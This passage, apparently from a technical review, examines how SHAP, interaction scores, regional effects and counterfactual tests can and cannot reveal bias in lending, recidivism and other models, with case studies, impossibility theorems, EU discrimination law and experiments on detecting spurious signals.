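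Archipelago's scores have a similar weakness when a bias reverses. Suppose the model is 50 + 10gc, the applicant has g = c = +1, and the reference case has g = c = −1. The detector finds a strong interaction, but the model gives both cases 60, so Archipelago's joint score for g and c is 0. The detector also checks only two settings of the other inputs. Tsang and colleagues justify this by assuming that the applicant's values do not form special combinations with reference values, which stand for the absence of a signal. That is plausible for a blank in a sentence but not for sex, since neither sex represents the absence of a signal.

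### Dividing the population into regions

Another approach keeps one effect per input but reports it separately for different parts of the population. In the model 50 + 10gc, the partial dependence plot for group is a flat line at 50 because it averages over work patterns. But in the curves for individual applicants, as g goes from −1 to +1, the score rises from 40 to 60 for those with regular hours and falls from 60 to 40 for those with irregular hours.

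*Interpretability-by-Design with Accurate Locally Additive Models and Conditional Feature Effects* (2026) measures this disagreement by the typical distance between individual effects and their average. The distance is 10 points here and 0 in the additive model. Splitting the applicants by work pattern reduces it to 0 in each half, and the two regional plots show the reversal.

*REPID* (2022) finds such splits for one input at a time. A more general method by Herbinger and colleagues, GADGET, looks for a single set of regions that works for several inputs. It chooses the split that most reduces the differences between individual effects, then repeats the search within each part. It works with SHAP scores as well as partial dependence plots. The software package *Effector* (2024) offers regional versions of five methods and reports how much individual effects vary around each average curve.

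Herbinger and colleagues tested GADGET on 3,373 Black and white defendants from the COMPAS records. They trained a model to predict whether COMPAS rated a defendant's risk of violent reoffending as high or low, based on age, number of prior crimes, type of charge, ethnicity and gender. On average, the model's predicted risk was slightly higher for Black defendants than for white ones, and for women than for men. GADGET split the defendants first by age, at about 32, and then by prior crimes. These splits produced four groups and removed 86 per cent of the variation between individual effects.

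The differences by ethnicity and gender were small among older defendants with few prior crimes and younger ones with many. They were larger among older defendants with many prior crimes and younger ones with few. An auditor who saw only the average would have underestimated the differences for these last two groups. But part of the pattern may come from the probability scale. The first two groups probably had the lowest and highest predicted risks, and the same change in log-odds changes a probability less when it is near 0 or 1. Ethnicity could therefore have the same effect on the log-odds for every defendant and still appear to interact with age. Even so, defendants in the middle of the risk range would be the most likely to receive a different rating because of their ethnicity.

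This kind of search can miss interactions if it calculates SHAP scores only once. In a simulation, Herbinger and colleagues made the effect of one input depend on four others in a hierarchy, so that the second split mattered only after the first. In 30 runs with a boosted-tree model, every version of GADGET found the first split. The version that calculated SHAP scores only once made the second split in 10 per cent of runs, compared with about 90 per cent for partial dependence and for SHAP scores recalculated within each region. SHAP divides a three-way effect among three inputs, so each input's scores reflect too little of it. An auditor who calculates SHAP scores for a whole population and then sorts them by subgroup could miss a deeper interaction for the same reason.

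### Tests on intersectional groups

An intersectional group, such as Black women, is defined by two or more protected attributes. On average, a model can treat women the same as men and Black people the same as white people, but still treat Black women worse. Researchers call this fairness gerrymandering. The model 50 + 10gc would do this if c stood for race instead of work pattern. *Intersectional Divergence* (2025) compared errors in three datasets that record both race and sex, and found that checking a single protected attribute was not enough to understand a model's biases.

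Kokhlikyan, Alsallakh and colleagues (2022), in *Bias Mitigation Framework for Intersectional Subgroups in Neural Networks*, give an example from the records of about 20,000 American law students. Their network predicted who would pass the bar exam. Among students who passed, it correctly predicted this for 96 per cent of white men and 77 per cent of Black women. When they retrained it without race and gender, the figure for Black women rose to 83 per cent and the figure for white men did not change.

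The share of successful students whom the network recognised differed by up to 55 percentage points between combinations of race and gender, so it must have been below half in the worst-served group. Blanking out race and gender in the test data reduced this gap only to 53 points, which suggests that most of it came through other inputs. But it reduced the largest gap in the false-positive rate, the share of failing students predicted to pass, from 14 points to 5. Race and gender therefore had a much larger direct influence on false positives than on the failure to recognise successful students.

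Kokhlikyan and colleagues then used Archipelago and found relatively strong interactions between gender and age and between race and full-time study. After they retrained the network to break the link between protected attributes and its predictions, these interactions largely disappeared, and the recognition rates became 94 per cent for white men and 90 per cent for Black women. This supports the claim that interaction scores can indicate a context-dependent bias. However, Archipelago squares its measure of strength, so its scores do not show whom the interactions favoured. The retraining also changed the whole network, so it didn't test whether the two interactions had caused the gap between white men and Black women.

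Chang, Han and colleagues found weaker evidence that interactions carry bias. In *Towards Assumption-free Bias Mitigation* (2023), they compared an ordinary neural network with AutoInt, a network designed to model interactions. AutoInt had a larger gap in average outcomes on three of four datasets, and a larger gap in error rates on all four. Some of the increases were tiny, such as from 0.101 to 0.103 for the error-rate gap in the census data. An ordinary network can also learn interactions, and the comparison covered one protected attribute at a time.

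An auditor can also average individual attributions within each subgroup. *Cohort Shapley value for algorithmic fairness* (Mase, Owen and Seiler, 2021) does this for 5,278 Black and white defendants in the COMPAS records. Its method, cohort Shapley, is a form of conditional SHAP that needs only the tool's recorded ratings. It averages the ratings of real defendants who match a person on the known inputs, so it never creates impossible combinations of inputs. The average attribution to race was +0.067 for Black defendants and −0.101 for white defendants, with a prediction of reoffending coded as 1 and no such prediction coded as 0.

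The individual scores are more informative than these averages. Race had a positive score for every Black defendant and a negative score for every white one, so neither group had opposite scores that could cancel, as they do in 50 + 10gc. For some other measures that Mase and colleagues studied, the two groups' scores overlapped. A consistent sign does not rule out a reversal in some subgroup, as the model 50 + 6g + 10gc showed. These scores also do not establish that COMPAS used race, which was reportedly not among its inputs.

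*Fairness Analysis with Shapley-Owen Effects* (2024) scores a set of sensitive inputs together, such as gender and ethnicity, and lets an auditor limit the importance of the whole set. The score could reveal that a model relies on their combination, but it doesn't show which group benefits.

*MESD* (Popoola and Sheppard, 2026) compares the stability of explanations across groups. The method makes small changes to each person's data, recalculates a blend of SHAP and LIME scores, and measures how much the explanation changes. A perfectly stable explanation scores 1. In one recidivism dataset, the smallest of four groups defined by race and gender scored 0.65, while the other three scored between 0.72 and 0.75. A less stable explanation is less useful to the person who receives it, but stability doesn't measure the direction of a bias. For example, the model 50 + 10gc could produce equally stable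 explanations for everyone.

### The cost of examining more combinations

Exact interaction scores take far more computation than ordinary ones. A model with 20 inputs has 190 pairs and 1,140 triples to score. Lundberg and colleagues estimated that, on their kidney-disease data, sampling methods would need almost two days of processor time for the ordinary scores and more than three years for the interaction scores. This is largely no longer a problem for models built from decision trees. *Beyond TreeSHAP* (Muschalik, Fumagalli and colleagues, 2024) presents a method that calculates interactions of any size in a single pass through each tree.

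For other models, exact Shapley-Taylor scores, like exact SHAP values, are impractical to compute when there are many inputs. In tests on text, Dhamdhere and colleagues therefore shortlisted the most influential inputs and scored interactions only among those. This is risky if the shortlist relies on signed averages, because it would then leave out the group input in the model 50 + 10gc.

Faster computation does not make the results easier to read or prevent false alarms. If an auditor tested 190 pairs at the usual 5 per cent threshold, about nine or ten would appear significant even if none of the inputs interacted. Testing the triples would add about 57 more false alarms. An auditor concerned only with sex has less to test, because only 19 pairs and 171 triples include it.

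Herbinger and colleagues offer a test that reduces false detections of interactions. They shuffle the outcomes, retrain the model, and compare how much individual effects disagree in the real model with how much they disagree by chance. In one simulation, an input had no interactions but was correlated with one that did. GADGET still used it to form regions, but stopped when the researchers first screened the inputs with their test.

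Small subgroups are a harder problem. *Intersectional Fairness via Mixed-Integer Optimization* (2026) notes that the number of intersections grows exponentially with the number of protected attributes, which leaves few people in each. The law school data contain 580 Black women who passed the bar exam. If a fifth of them were in the test set, the recognition rate of 77 per cent would have a margin of error of about 8 points, so the difference from white men is too large to be chance. But the data contain only 20 women in the "other" race category who failed, so a false positive rate for that group would be based on about four people.

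Popoola and Sheppard deal with noisy estimates by pulling each group's result towards the average for everyone. A group with n members keeps a share n/(n + λ) of its own estimate, where the user chooses λ. If λ is 25, the estimate for a group of 25 people moves halfway to the average. They attribute the score of 0.65 to the group's small size and use this adjustment to reduce the gap, but they also cite the gap as a disparity that their measure detects. The adjustment shrinks a gap by the same proportion whether it comes from noise or from a real disparity. If a model really took 10 points from those 25 people and the average effect were 0, the adjusted estimate would be a loss of only 5.

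Cohort Shapley runs short of data in the same way. Mase and colleagues sorted defendants by prior crimes, age, race, gender and type of charge into 120 possible combinations, with an average of about 44 people in each. Continuous inputs such as income would first have to be divided into bands. *Variable importance without impossible data* (2022) acknowledges that such bands can seem arbitrary but describes them as more transparent than a second model that estimates the missing values. Wide bands can hide a bias that affects only part of a band, but narrowing them may leave almost nobody to compare an applicant with.

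## The view that auditors should test the model directly

Scores for pairs of inputs and for subgroups make an explanation more detailed, but an auditor still has to infer from them how the model's output would change if a person's sex or ethnic group were different. Some researchers consider this inference unreliable and often unnecessary. An auditor who can run a model often enough to calculate SHAP values can also run it on a woman's loan application, run it again with the sex changed to male, and compare the results.

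### The impossibility theorems

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2024), in *Impossibility theorems for feature attribution*, prove that SHAP can do no better than random guessing at some questions about how a flexible model, such as a neural network, behaves near a given case. Their proof covers every attribution method that is complete and linear. A method is complete if its scores add up to the difference between the model's output and its average output over the background data:

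$$\sum_i\phi_i(f,x)=f(x)-\mathbb{E}[f(X)]$$

It is linear if the scores for a weighted sum of two models, f and h, are the same weighted sum of their separate scores:

$$\phi_i(af+bh,\,x)=a\,\phi_i(f,x)+b\,\phi_i(h,x)$$

SHAP and Integrated Gradients meet both conditions. Integrated Gradients adds up a model's sensitivity to each input along a straight path from a baseline to the case being explained. The theorems do not cover LIME, because its coefficients need not add up to the model's output.

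Bilodeau and colleagues treat an audit question as a choice between two hypotheses about the model. For example, an auditor might ask whether an applicant would receive a lower score if they belonged to the other group. Hypothesis H₀ is that changing the group does not lower the score, and H₁ is that it lowers the score by at least 10 points. The auditor needs a rule for choosing between them based on the SHAP scores.

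The rule's sensitivity is the probability that it reports a drop when there is one, and its specificity is the probability that it reports no drop when there is none. Since the auditor does not know which model they are facing, each probability refers to the least favourable model that fits the hypothesis:

$$\text{sensitivity}=\inf_{f\in H_1}P(\text{verdict }H_1),\qquad \text{specificity}=\inf_{f\in H_0}P(\text{verdict }H_0)$$

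Someone who ignores the scores and reports a drop with probability p has a sensitivity of p and a specificity of 1 − p, which add up to 1 whatever p is. The theorem states that if the class of possible models is rich enough, no rule based on the attributions can achieve a higher total:

$$\text{sensitivity}+\text{specificity}\le 1$$

The proof needs only two models with the same attributions, one under each hypothesis. Because the rule depends only on the attributions, it reports a drop with the same probability q for both models. Its sensitivity is then at most q and its specificity at most 1 − q.

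### Different behaviour with the same scores

Such a pair can arise even when income is the only input. Suppose the background data consist of five people who earn £20,000, £30,000, £40,000, £50,000 and £60,000. One model gives them credit scores of 20, 35, 60, 65 and 70, and another gives them 70, 65, 60, 35 and 20. Both models average 50, and both give 60 to the person who earns £40,000, so income has a SHAP score of 10 for that person in each. A pay rise would increase that person's credit score under the first model but reduce it under the second.

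The general proof works the same way. Bilodeau and colleagues give a model whatever behaviour they want near the case, then adjust its outputs for more distant background cases until the attributions are the same as before. This requires a model that can change in one place without changing in another, as a neural network of moderate size can.

An audit for direct bias faces the same difficulty. The applicant in the earlier example has g = c = +1, where g is the group and c = +1 means regular hours, and all four combinations of g and c are equally common in the population. The table shows the credit scores that three models give to each combination.

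| Model | This applicant | Same group, irregular hours | Other group, regular hours | Other group, irregular hours | SHAP score for group | Effect of changing only the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | 50 | 50 | 40 | +5 | −10 |
| B | 60 | 60 | 60 | 20 | +5 | 0 |
| C | 60 | 70 | 70 | 0 | +5 | +10 |

Model A is the additive model, 50 + 5g + 5c. In model B, changing the applicant's group makes no difference, and in model C it raises the score by 10 points. SHAP still gives 5 to group and 5 to work pattern in all three, because the score in the "other group, irregular hours" column offsets the changes in the two columns before it. Model A satisfies H₁, while B and C satisfy H₀, and an auditor who has only the SHAP scores cannot tell which model the lender uses. The auditor can find out by running the model once more, with g = −1.

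Interaction scores would also distinguish these models, because the interactions between group and work pattern are 0, −10 and −20. With more inputs, the auditor might also need scores for triples and larger combinations, but the direct test would still take only one extra run.

### How far the theorems reach

The theorems describe the worst case. They show that two models can have the same attributions but behave differently, but a lender who trains a network in the ordinary way may be unlikely to produce anything like model C. The theorems also concern only behaviour near one case, so they do not rule out other uses of SHAP, such as dividing the average gap between two groups among the inputs. They do not apply to linear models, which cannot behave one way near the applicant and another way elsewhere. An auditor can recover an input's weight in a linear model by dividing its marginal SHAP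 score by the applicant's value minus the average, unless the two are equal.

Bilodeau and colleagues also ran experiments on eight datasets to see whether the problem arises in practice. They report that using SHAP and Integrated Gradients scores to infer how trained networks behaved was often close to random guessing. This suggests that the problem is not limited to specially built models. But the tasks they had in mind were finding spurious inputs and advising people how to change a decision, so the results do not show how often SHAP would mislead an auditor about sex or race.

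Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, investigate how simple a model must be for an explanation to help. They start with all the models that could have produced a given prediction, then keep only those that would also have produced the same explanation. They call the explanation informative if the remaining models can label a random sample of other cases in fewer ways than before. By this definition, marginal SHAP is uninformative for decision trees of unlimited depth but informative for shallow ones. The negative results hold for any finite number of explanations, so collecting more does not remove the problem.

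A lender could therefore make its SHAP scores more useful by proving that its model is simple. This may be difficult because many lending models add up hundreds of shallow trees, and the sum can be as complicated as one very deep tree. Günther and colleagues think the limitation matters less to developers looking for errors in their own models than to people who need a reliable explanation in a legal dispute.

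*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* recommends defining the question precisely and then running the model repeatedly. If an applicant wants to know whether earning slightly more would raise their score, the auditor can pick several slightly higher incomes, run the model on each and count how often the score rises. Bilodeau and colleagues find that this simple approach can outperform many complicated attribution methods.

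Direct queries also have limits. A sufficiently complex model could behave in any way at incomes the auditor didn't test, just as it could behave in any way that left the SHAP scores unchanged. But a query gives an exact result for the case tested. To find out how the lender's model would have scored its 10,000 past applicants as members of the other group, the auditor can test all 10,000 without having to infer any of the scores.

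### An input that determines the prediction but scores zero

João Marques-Silva and colleagues raise a different objection to SHAP. They argue that its scores can mislead even someone who knows the model completely and calculates the scores exactly. *Explainability is Not a Game*, a 2024 article, illustrates this with a small classifier that predicts how many extracurricular activities a college student will take up.

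| | Humanities | Arts | Sciences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honours student, urban or non-urban household | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Other student, urban household | 0 | 7 | 0 |
| Other student, non-urban household | 0 | 4 | 0 |

The student has honours status, comes from an urban household and studies science, and the classifier predicts 1. All twelve combinations of inputs are equally likely. SHAP gives honours status a score of 0, the urban household 0.08 and the field of study −0.50, even though the classifier predicts 1 for every honours student, regardless of household or field.

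The score is exactly zero because the increases and decreases cancel when averaged over all the orders in which the features can be revealed. With nothing else known, learning that someone is an honours student lowers the expected number of activities from 1.42 to 1. If we already know the student studies science, it raises the expected number from 0.5 to 1.

The article calls an input relevant if it belongs to a set of inputs whose values guarantee the prediction, where removing any input from the set would lose that guarantee. Honours status guarantees the prediction by itself, so it is the only relevant input, but SHAP ranks it last.

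The first input's SHAP score of zero is correct as an average contribution, and a defender of SHAP could reply that the scores were never meant to measure what guarantees a prediction. But the example gives an auditor good reason to worry. If the first input were sex, changing it would change this person's prediction from 1 to 0, while changing either of the other inputs alone would have no effect. An auditor who relied on the SHAP scores would investigate the other two inputs and ignore sex.

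The ranking also depends on students who have little in common with this one. If the predictions for arts students without honours were 3 and 2 instead of 7 and 4, honours status would score 0.28 and rank first, even though the predictions for all honours students stayed the same.

Marques-Silva and colleagues chose the 7 and the 4 to make the score for honours status zero, and *The Explanation Game* (2025) describes using the same technique to build other examples. It is less clear how often such failures occur by accident. When the researchers examined every yes-or-no classifier with four yes-or-no inputs, they found none in which every relevant input scored zero and every irrelevant input had a nonzero score. More than 99 per cent had at least one of the milder problems on their list. This survey counts every possible classifier equally, however strange, so it is weak evidence about the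 ones that lenders train.

### Scores based on what guarantees a prediction

In *Towards trustable SHAP scores*, Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2024) blame the value function for these failures and keep the Shapley formula. In their main alternative, v(S) is 1 if fixing the inputs in S guarantees the prediction and 0 otherwise. For the honours student, every set that includes honours status has value 1 and every other set has value 0, so honours status scores 1 and the other two inputs score 0. Under this definition, an input scores 0 exactly when it is irrelevant.

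This corrects the student example but does not answer the auditor's question about models A, B and C. If only an identical credit score counts as the same prediction, we must fix both group and work pattern to guarantee a credit score of 60 in models A and C, while fixing either one is enough in model B. The revised method gives group a score of one half in all three models, even though changing the applicant's group lowers the credit score in one, leaves it unchanged in another and raises it in the third. The revised scores also cannot be negative, so they never show which group an input favours.

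Létoffé and colleagues also propose a simpler repair, which is to run ordinary SHAP on a yes-or-no version of the model that records only whether its prediction matches the one for the case being explained. They tried this on six small decision trees from earlier critiques of SHAP. Ordinary SHAP ranked an irrelevant input above a relevant one for 43 of the 112 possible cases, and the repaired version did so for none. The trees were known examples of failure, and the researchers acknowledge that the repair offers no guarantee for other models.

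The fully revised scores are harder to calculate, and there is no known efficient way to compute them for some types of model that ordinary SHAP handles efficiently. *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2026) describes a tool called nuSHAP that estimates the scores. For complex models, it checks each set of inputs against a sample of cases and accepts that the set guarantees the prediction if no case in the sample contradicts it. This becomes unreliable when the set is large, because the sample may contain nobody else with the same values. A combination of age, job, income and postcode could appear to guarantee a refusal because only one person in the sample has it.

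In tests on eleven datasets, nuSHAP often ranked inputs differently from the standard SHAP tool. Létoffé and colleagues measured agreement by rank-biased overlap, which gives most weight to the top of each ranking and equals 1 when the rankings match. The average overlap ranged from 0 for images of handwritten digits to 0.84 for a small dataset of iris flowers. They describe this as essentially no correlation, which is too strong for their smaller models. Low overlap shows only that the tools measure different things, not which would be more useful in an audit.

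### How a counterfactual test works

If r stands for all the inputs except sex, the result of a counterfactual test for a woman is

$$\Delta(r)=f(\text{man},r)-f(\text{woman},r)$$

Suppose again that a lender deducts ten points from women who work irregular hours, and that these women make up one in ten of its female applicants. The auditor runs the model on a real application from a woman, changes only the sex, runs the model again and subtracts the first score from the second. Repeating this for every female applicant gives a difference of 0 for nine in ten of them and +10 for the rest.

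The average difference is only one point, so the auditor should keep the whole list of differences. Sorting it by the other inputs shows that every ten-point difference belongs to someone with irregular hours. The auditor should also check the sign of each difference, because a bias that reverses with working hours, as in the model 50 + 10gc, could average out to zero.

The test needs no background data and no rule for dividing joint effects. It takes two runs per applicant for an attribute with two values. If race has five categories, comparing each applicant with all the alternatives takes five runs, and the auditor has to decide which comparisons matter. Where possible, the auditor should compare the model's numerical scores as well as its decisions. A ten-point deduction may leave one woman above the approval threshold and push another below it, and an auditor who compared only decisions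 would miss the first deduction.

Counterfactual explanations have a similar name but a different purpose. They search for the smallest change of any kind that would reverse a decision, such as owing £2,000 less. A woman could receive that explanation from a model that would also have approved her if she were a man. To find out whether sex affects the decision, the auditor must change the applicant's sex in the model's input.

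### The assumptions behind a counterfactual test

Counterfactual tests avoid some of SHAP's assumptions but make others. The auditor must choose which attribute to change, and the model must have an input for it. Cickovic and Serafino introduce their post on explanation methods with the 2019 Apple Card case, in which women appeared to receive lower credit limits than men with similar profiles, although gender was not an input. If a tester had added a gender field and changed it, the model's output would have stayed the same.

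Changing the group would likewise leave the output of the postcode model 50 + 10z the same. The auditor could change the postcode instead, but would first have to suspect that it is a proxy for group. Even then, the test would show only how postcode affects the output, and the auditor would need data on where the groups live to connect that effect to a difference between the groups.

The altered case must also be realistic. If the auditor changes a man's sex to female in the Census Income data but leaves the relationship column alone, the record may describe a woman listed as a husband. The training data may contain almost no such records, so the model's output could reflect how it handles unusual combinations more than how it treats women. Changing "husband" to "wife" as well makes the case more plausible, but the test then measures the joint effect of both changes.

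An auditor who changes a man into a woman in a test has to decide whether to change each correlated input too, such as the job title, the working hours or the gap in the employment record. If group membership influences where people live and the auditor lets the postcode change with the group, the postcode model produces an average difference of 16 points instead of 0. Counterfactual testing therefore involves a choice similar to the one between marginal and causal SHAP, and anyone who changes more than the named attribute needs a view about what causes what.

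Developers can also train a model to pass the test. The network that Frye and colleagues retrained to ignore changes of sex would do well on it, even though retraining barely changed the network's predictions. A dishonest developer could also build a model that detects implausible test cases and behaves well only on those. Developers can manipulate marginal SHAP results in a similar way.

Finally, the test cases must include the circumstances in which the bias occurs. If a bias affects a proportion ρ of applicants and the auditor tests n of them at random, the probability of missing it altogether is

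$$(1-\rho)^n$$

An auditor who tests 30 women has a 4 per cent chance of missing the deduction that applies to one woman in ten. If it applied only to women under 25 who work irregular hours, and they were one in a hundred female applicants, the chance of missing it with 30 tests would be 74 per cent. The auditor would need about 300 tests to reduce that to 5 per cent. Even if one of the women tested did receive the deduction, her result might look like an oddity until the auditor tested more women like her.

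Testing every past applicant removes this sampling error but leaves out people who never applied. A lender may have few applications from young women with irregular hours because they expect to be refused. The auditor can invent applications to fill the gap, but some may be unrealistic. Testers face the same choices with text, for example when they swap the group named in a post to check a hate speech detector.

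A difference in a counterfactual test also does not prove that the model is unfair. In the aptitude test example, a counterfactual test would detect the points the model adds for one ethnic group, but not whether this correction was justified. *Explainable AI needs formalization* lists counterfactual explanations, along with SHAP and LIME, among the methods that give weight to suppressors, such as breakfast in the diabetes example.

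### Explanations as evidence of discrimination

A discrimination claim must connect a model's behaviour to a legal definition. Vale, El-Sharif and Ali (2022), in *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) post-hoc explainability methods*, examine whether post-hoc explanations can do this under European Union law. Discrimination is direct when members of a protected group are treated less favourably than others because of a criterion that refers directly to the protected characteristic, and indirect when the criterion appears neutral.

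In a summary of the article, El-Sharif explains that a model's results may be biased against a whole group, or against some of its members "under certain circumstances". The second kind corresponds to context-dependent bias. The article concludes that explanations are often useful but cannot be the only safeguard, because they cannot reliably show that discrimination is absent. One reason is that they are not designed to compare outcomes between groups, which is central to EU non-discrimination law. Others are that they only approximate the model and can vary from one run to the next.

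These technical objections apply more to LIME than to exact SHAP values, which do not vary between runs on the same background data. But the case for testing the model directly also holds for exact values. In the classifier for college students, a decisive input has a SHAP value of zero, and the same thing could happen with sex.

An attribution can still help a claimant who already has evidence of a disadvantage. Suppose a lender approves fewer applicants from one ethnic group, and marginal SHAP assigns most of the gap to postcode. The approval rates are evidence of the disadvantage, and the attribution helps explain it by identifying an apparently neutral criterion the claimant can challenge. For a claim of direct discrimination, a counterfactual test is closer to the legal question because it can show that the model scores the same application differently when only the protected attribute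 changes.

Claimants rarely have access to the model or to other people's results. Grozdanovski (2025), in *Non-discrimination law, the GDPR, the AI act*, considers how EU legislation could help them learn about algorithmic discrimination before a trial. One route was a proposed directive on AI liability, but the proposal has been withdrawn.

Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, consider what a person needs to overturn an individual decision. They compare explanations with common-sense expectations about how a model should behave. Suppose LIME indicates that asking for a larger loan would improve an applicant's chances, and the applicant rightly finds this absurd. Under certain conditions on how well LIME's line fits, the model's estimate must then be wrong for somebody with similar inputs. But it may still be right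 for this applicant, and since most models are wrong somewhere, the lender has little reason to reverse the decision.

Freiesleben and colleagues prove similar results for counterfactual explanations and for Anchors, a method that looks for simple rules under which a prediction nearly always stays the same. They do not analyse ordinary SHAP. In a footnote, they reject the related method of counterfactual Shapley values because it relies heavily on predictions for cases far from the applicant. The score in the college classifier example has the same weakness, since an honours student's score changed with the predictions for arts students without honours.

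They propose three stronger kinds of evidence. The first is disagreement among equally good models. Suppose the lender trains 100 models that differ only in arbitrary choices, such as the random seed, and 30 approve the applicant while 70 refuse. Whichever decision is correct, at least 30 of the models are wrong, so a model picked at random has at least a 30 per cent chance of being wrong about this person. The second is proof that the lender used incorrect information and that the correct information would change the decision. The third is new evidence that the model did not consider.

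This evidence can justify overturning a decision without showing discrimination. Freiesleben and colleagues define a correct decision by the lender's own aims and the risk it has agreed to take, and they set aside challenges on ethical grounds. They acknowledge that this standard is a problem when the data reflect discrimination. If past discrimination has made members of one group more likely to default, a model that predicts this accurately would make correct decisions by the lender's standard. A claimant would then have to argue that the standard itself was unlawful.

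One of their recommendations would nevertheless help with discrimination claims. They want applicants to have limited access to the model so they can see how it responds to different inputs. They suggest this mainly to check the effect of incorrect information, but a woman could also use it to run a counterfactual test on her own application if sex was an input and the lender let her change it.

Freiesleben and colleagues argue that European law may already support such access. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right to contest certain fully automated decisions. In its 2023 judgment on the German credit agency SCHUFA, the European Court of Justice interpreted "decision" broadly enough to cover credit scoring. The regulation barely explains what the right to contest involves, and lenders could object that giving applicants access would expose commercial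 secrets.

Even with access to the model, a single applicant could establish only part of a claim. If changing the sex on her application turned a refusal into an approval, she would have strong evidence that the model treated her less favourably because she was a woman. But the lender could still be disadvantaging women through working hours or job history even if that change made no difference, and she would need other applicants' results to find out.

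## Whether explanations can reveal a bias nobody has named

An auditor can run a counterfactual test only for a bias they have thought of. If they change an applicant's sex and rerun the model, they learn nothing about a bias against people with an unusual job title. SHAP and LIME score every input, so they might reveal a problem nobody had suspected. Researchers disagree over whether people discover problems this way or only confirm suspicions they already had. The impossibility theorems do not settle this, because they have little bearing on what a person would notice.

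Most of the evidence comes from experiments with spurious signals, which are patterns in the input that predict the label but have no meaningful connection to the task, like the snow behind the wolves in the LIME demonstration. Ordinary accuracy tests rarely expose them. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) points out that test data often contain the same spurious correlations as the training data, so a model that relies on them still scores well.

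### Signals planted in X-rays and dog photographs

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc explanations may be ineffective for detecting unknown spurious correlation*, trained image models to rely on planted signals. The models judged a child's stage of development from a hand X-ray, graded arthritis from a knee X-ray, or named a dog's breed. The planted signal was a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background, and it always accompanied the same class. In the hand X-rays, for example, the tag marked children who had not reached puberty.

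To verify that a model relied on the signal, Adebayo and colleagues took images that the model had not assigned to class j, the class that went with the signal. They added the signal and ran the model again:

$$\text{spurious score}=P(\text{predicts } j \text{ with the signal}\mid\text{does not predict } j \text{ without it})$$

They called a model spurious if it scored above 0.85, and normal if it scored below 0.1 for all three signals and every class. This check is a counterfactual test that needs no explanation method, so anyone who already suspects the tag can test for it directly.

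Adebayo and colleagues then explained both kinds of model with four methods that produce a heatmap of the image from gradients, which measure how sensitive the output is to each pixel. They compared heatmaps with a standard index of visual similarity, on which 0.2 to 0.4 counts as weak, 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate and above 0.75 as high. The table gives the range across the four methods for the hand X-rays.

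| Measure | Heatmaps compared | Tag | Blur |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known signal | Spurious model's heatmap of an image with the signal, and an ideal heatmap that highlights only the signal | 0.65–0.81 | 0.13–0.21 |
| Cause for concern | Spurious and normal models' heatmaps of images without the signal | 0.35–0.75 | 0.24–0.64 |
| False alarm | Spurious and normal models' heatmaps of images with the signal | 0.51–0.68 | 0.47–0.51 |

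The known-signal scores show that the heatmaps highlighted the tag fairly well when the image contained it, but did not highlight the blur well. Someone who knew about the tag could pick images containing it and see it highlighted, but someone who didn't know might look only at images without it. The cause-for-concern measure covers this second case. A high score on it is bad because the spurious model's heatmaps then look much like a normal model's and give no reason for suspicion.

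Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the methods do not reveal an unknown signal. This follows from the score for guided backpropagation, which was 0.75 on the tag. The other three methods scored between 0.35 and 0.39, which is only weak similarity, so their heatmaps did change when the model relied on the tag. Two normal models might differ just as much, but the measure does not include that comparison. In any case, an auditor usually has no normal version of the model to compare it with.

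The false alarms also make heatmaps less useful for confirming a suspicion. Adebayo and colleagues compared models' heatmaps of tagged images with the ideal heatmap for a model that relies on the tag. On the dog photographs, the plain gradient method scored 0.76 for normal models, which ignored the tag, and 0.71 for spurious models, which depended on it. A person who suspected the tag and saw it highlighted would have learned almost nothing about whether their model relied on it.

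### What 200 people made of the explanations

Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, whether they would recommend a dog-breed model for use. Participants answered on a scale from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). The researchers warned one group, but not the other, about possible spurious signals. Participants saw heatmaps from a gradient method called SmoothGrad, scores for named concepts such as floppy ears, the training images that had most influenced a prediction, or predictions alone. The table gives the median answers.

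| Participants saw | Normal model, no warning | Spurious model, no warning | Normal model, warning | Spurious model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heatmaps | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Concept scores | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Predictions only | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |

No group rejected the spurious model without a warning, and only the people who saw concept scores rejected it when warned. Those scores can include the planted signal by name only if someone has thought to add it to the list of concepts.

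The heatmaps were of some use, since the median for the spurious model was one point lower with them. But the drop was the same with and without the warning, so there is no sign in this study that a warning helps people use heatmaps. Differences of one point may also be partly noise. Among people who were warned and saw only predictions, the median was higher for the spurious model than for the normal one, which is hard to explain as a judgement about the models.

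### Explainer Divergence Scores

Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, replied that these similarity measures are hard to interpret. They found that heatmaps of pure noise still scored 0.965 on the known-signal measure, compared with 1.000 for ideal heatmaps. They proposed instead training a classifier to identify whether an explanation came from a spurious model or a normal one. Random guessing would be right half the time, so an accuracy of 0.5 means that the classifier found no usable information.

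The idea comes from information theory. If the classifier is as good as possible, its average error, measured in bits, is

$$\text{loss}\approx 1-D_{JS}$$

where D_JS, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, is 0 if the two kinds of model produce the same range of explanations and 1 if their explanations never overlap. Real classifiers were seldom good enough for this to hold, so Cardozo and colleagues reported plain accuracy instead.

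For each planted signal (a small square, a stripe or noise over the whole picture), the researchers trained 100 spurious models and 100 normal ones to recognise simple shapes. They trained the classifier on explanations from 70 models of each kind and tested it on the remaining 30. With heatmaps from Integrated Gradients, it identified the kind of model correctly 72 to 83 per cent of the time on one set of shapes and at least 99 per cent on the other. Accuracy was 68 to 89 per cent with influential training images and 57 to 74 per cent with concept scores.

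The classifier also did better than chance on pictures that did not contain the signal and came from classes the signal had never accompanied. With heatmaps, its accuracy on these pictures was 59 to 69 per cent for the first set of shapes and at least 98 per cent for the second. These results show that explanations can contain traces of an unknown signal.

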